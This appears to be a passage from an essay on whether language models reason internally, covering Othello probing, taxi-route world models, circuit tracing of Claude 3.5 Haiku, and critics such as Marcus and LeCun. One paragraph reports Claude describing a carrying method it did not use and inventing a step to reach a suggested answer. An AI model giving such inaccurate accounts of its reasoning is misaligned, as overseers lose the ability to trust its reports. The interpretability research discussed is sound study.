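If the written steps are unreliable evidence of how a network reaches its answer, its internal vectors may be better evidence. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to continue games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. They gave it only lists of moves, such as "E3", not the board or the rules. It learned to make legal moves almost without error, even in games with openings they had left out of the training data.

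They then trained a small classifier to read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors, and it was wrong less than 2% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the vectors so that one piece changed colour. The network's next moves generally became legal for the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board, which a list of memorised games couldn't explain. Neel Nanda later found a simpler representation, in which the network recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move rather than whether it was black or white.

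Othello is a favourable case because it has exact rules and the model could train on millions of games. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours. Good predictions can come from an accurate internal model or from something much patchier, and researchers need tests like these to tell which.

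In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" in one pass, without writing out any steps. The researchers traced how its internal features influenced one another and found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a remembered association contributed too.

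This is the same kind of task as finding the profession of John's mother, and Claude did the two lookups in different layers. The inference is modest, but the intervention shows that the intermediate result helped cause the answer. Pavlick asks for this kind of evidence, and a chain of thought alone could not provide it.

The same study supports Kambhampati's doubts about the written text. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one. In a harder calculation with a suggested answer, it worked backwards from the suggestion to invent a step that would lead there. However, the researchers traced a simplified copy of the network and gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

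### Are these still the models the critics meant?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not the loop that generates its tokens. DeepSeek-R1 still produces one token at a time, as anyone can confirm from its public weights. So R1 is a fair test of the claim that an autoregressive transformer can't learn to solve problems in several steps, and it counts against that claim.

Other systems are harder to classify. FrontierMath lets a model run Python, Lean can reject a model's false proofs, and Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, describes the Navier–Stokes solution as the work of some 10,000 cooperating agents. A success by such a combination may not show what the model can do alone. The leading laboratories also don't publish full architectures. When Bubeck called the olympiad model a next-word prediction machine, outsiders could not check the claim, and The Decoder reports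 criticism that OpenAI had disclosed neither the architecture nor the training data. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results.

Marcus has used this uncertainty in his favour, arguing in the July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that a model which writes and runs code combines a neural network with symbolic software, as he had recommended for decades. This reasonably describes a model with Python, but it fits the olympiad result less well if the model really had no tools. It also makes his position harder to test, because he can treat failures as evidence against language models and successes with tools as evidence for symbolic methods. A month earlier, he had welcomed *The Illusion of Thinking* as support for his long-held view that neural networks generalise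 poorly beyond their training data.

LeCun's objection has moved from whether written steps can work to whether they are a sensible way to reason. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2025, he argued that a system should reason in an abstract internal representation instead of searching through sequences of tokens. He left Meta at the end of that year to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company he said would aim to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. The mathematical results don't refute this programme, because a computer can check a proof with software such as Lean, but no equivalent exists for physical tasks such as pouring a cup of coffee. However, his Harvard slides made a different argument from the claim that another design would reason better, more efficiently or about more of the world.
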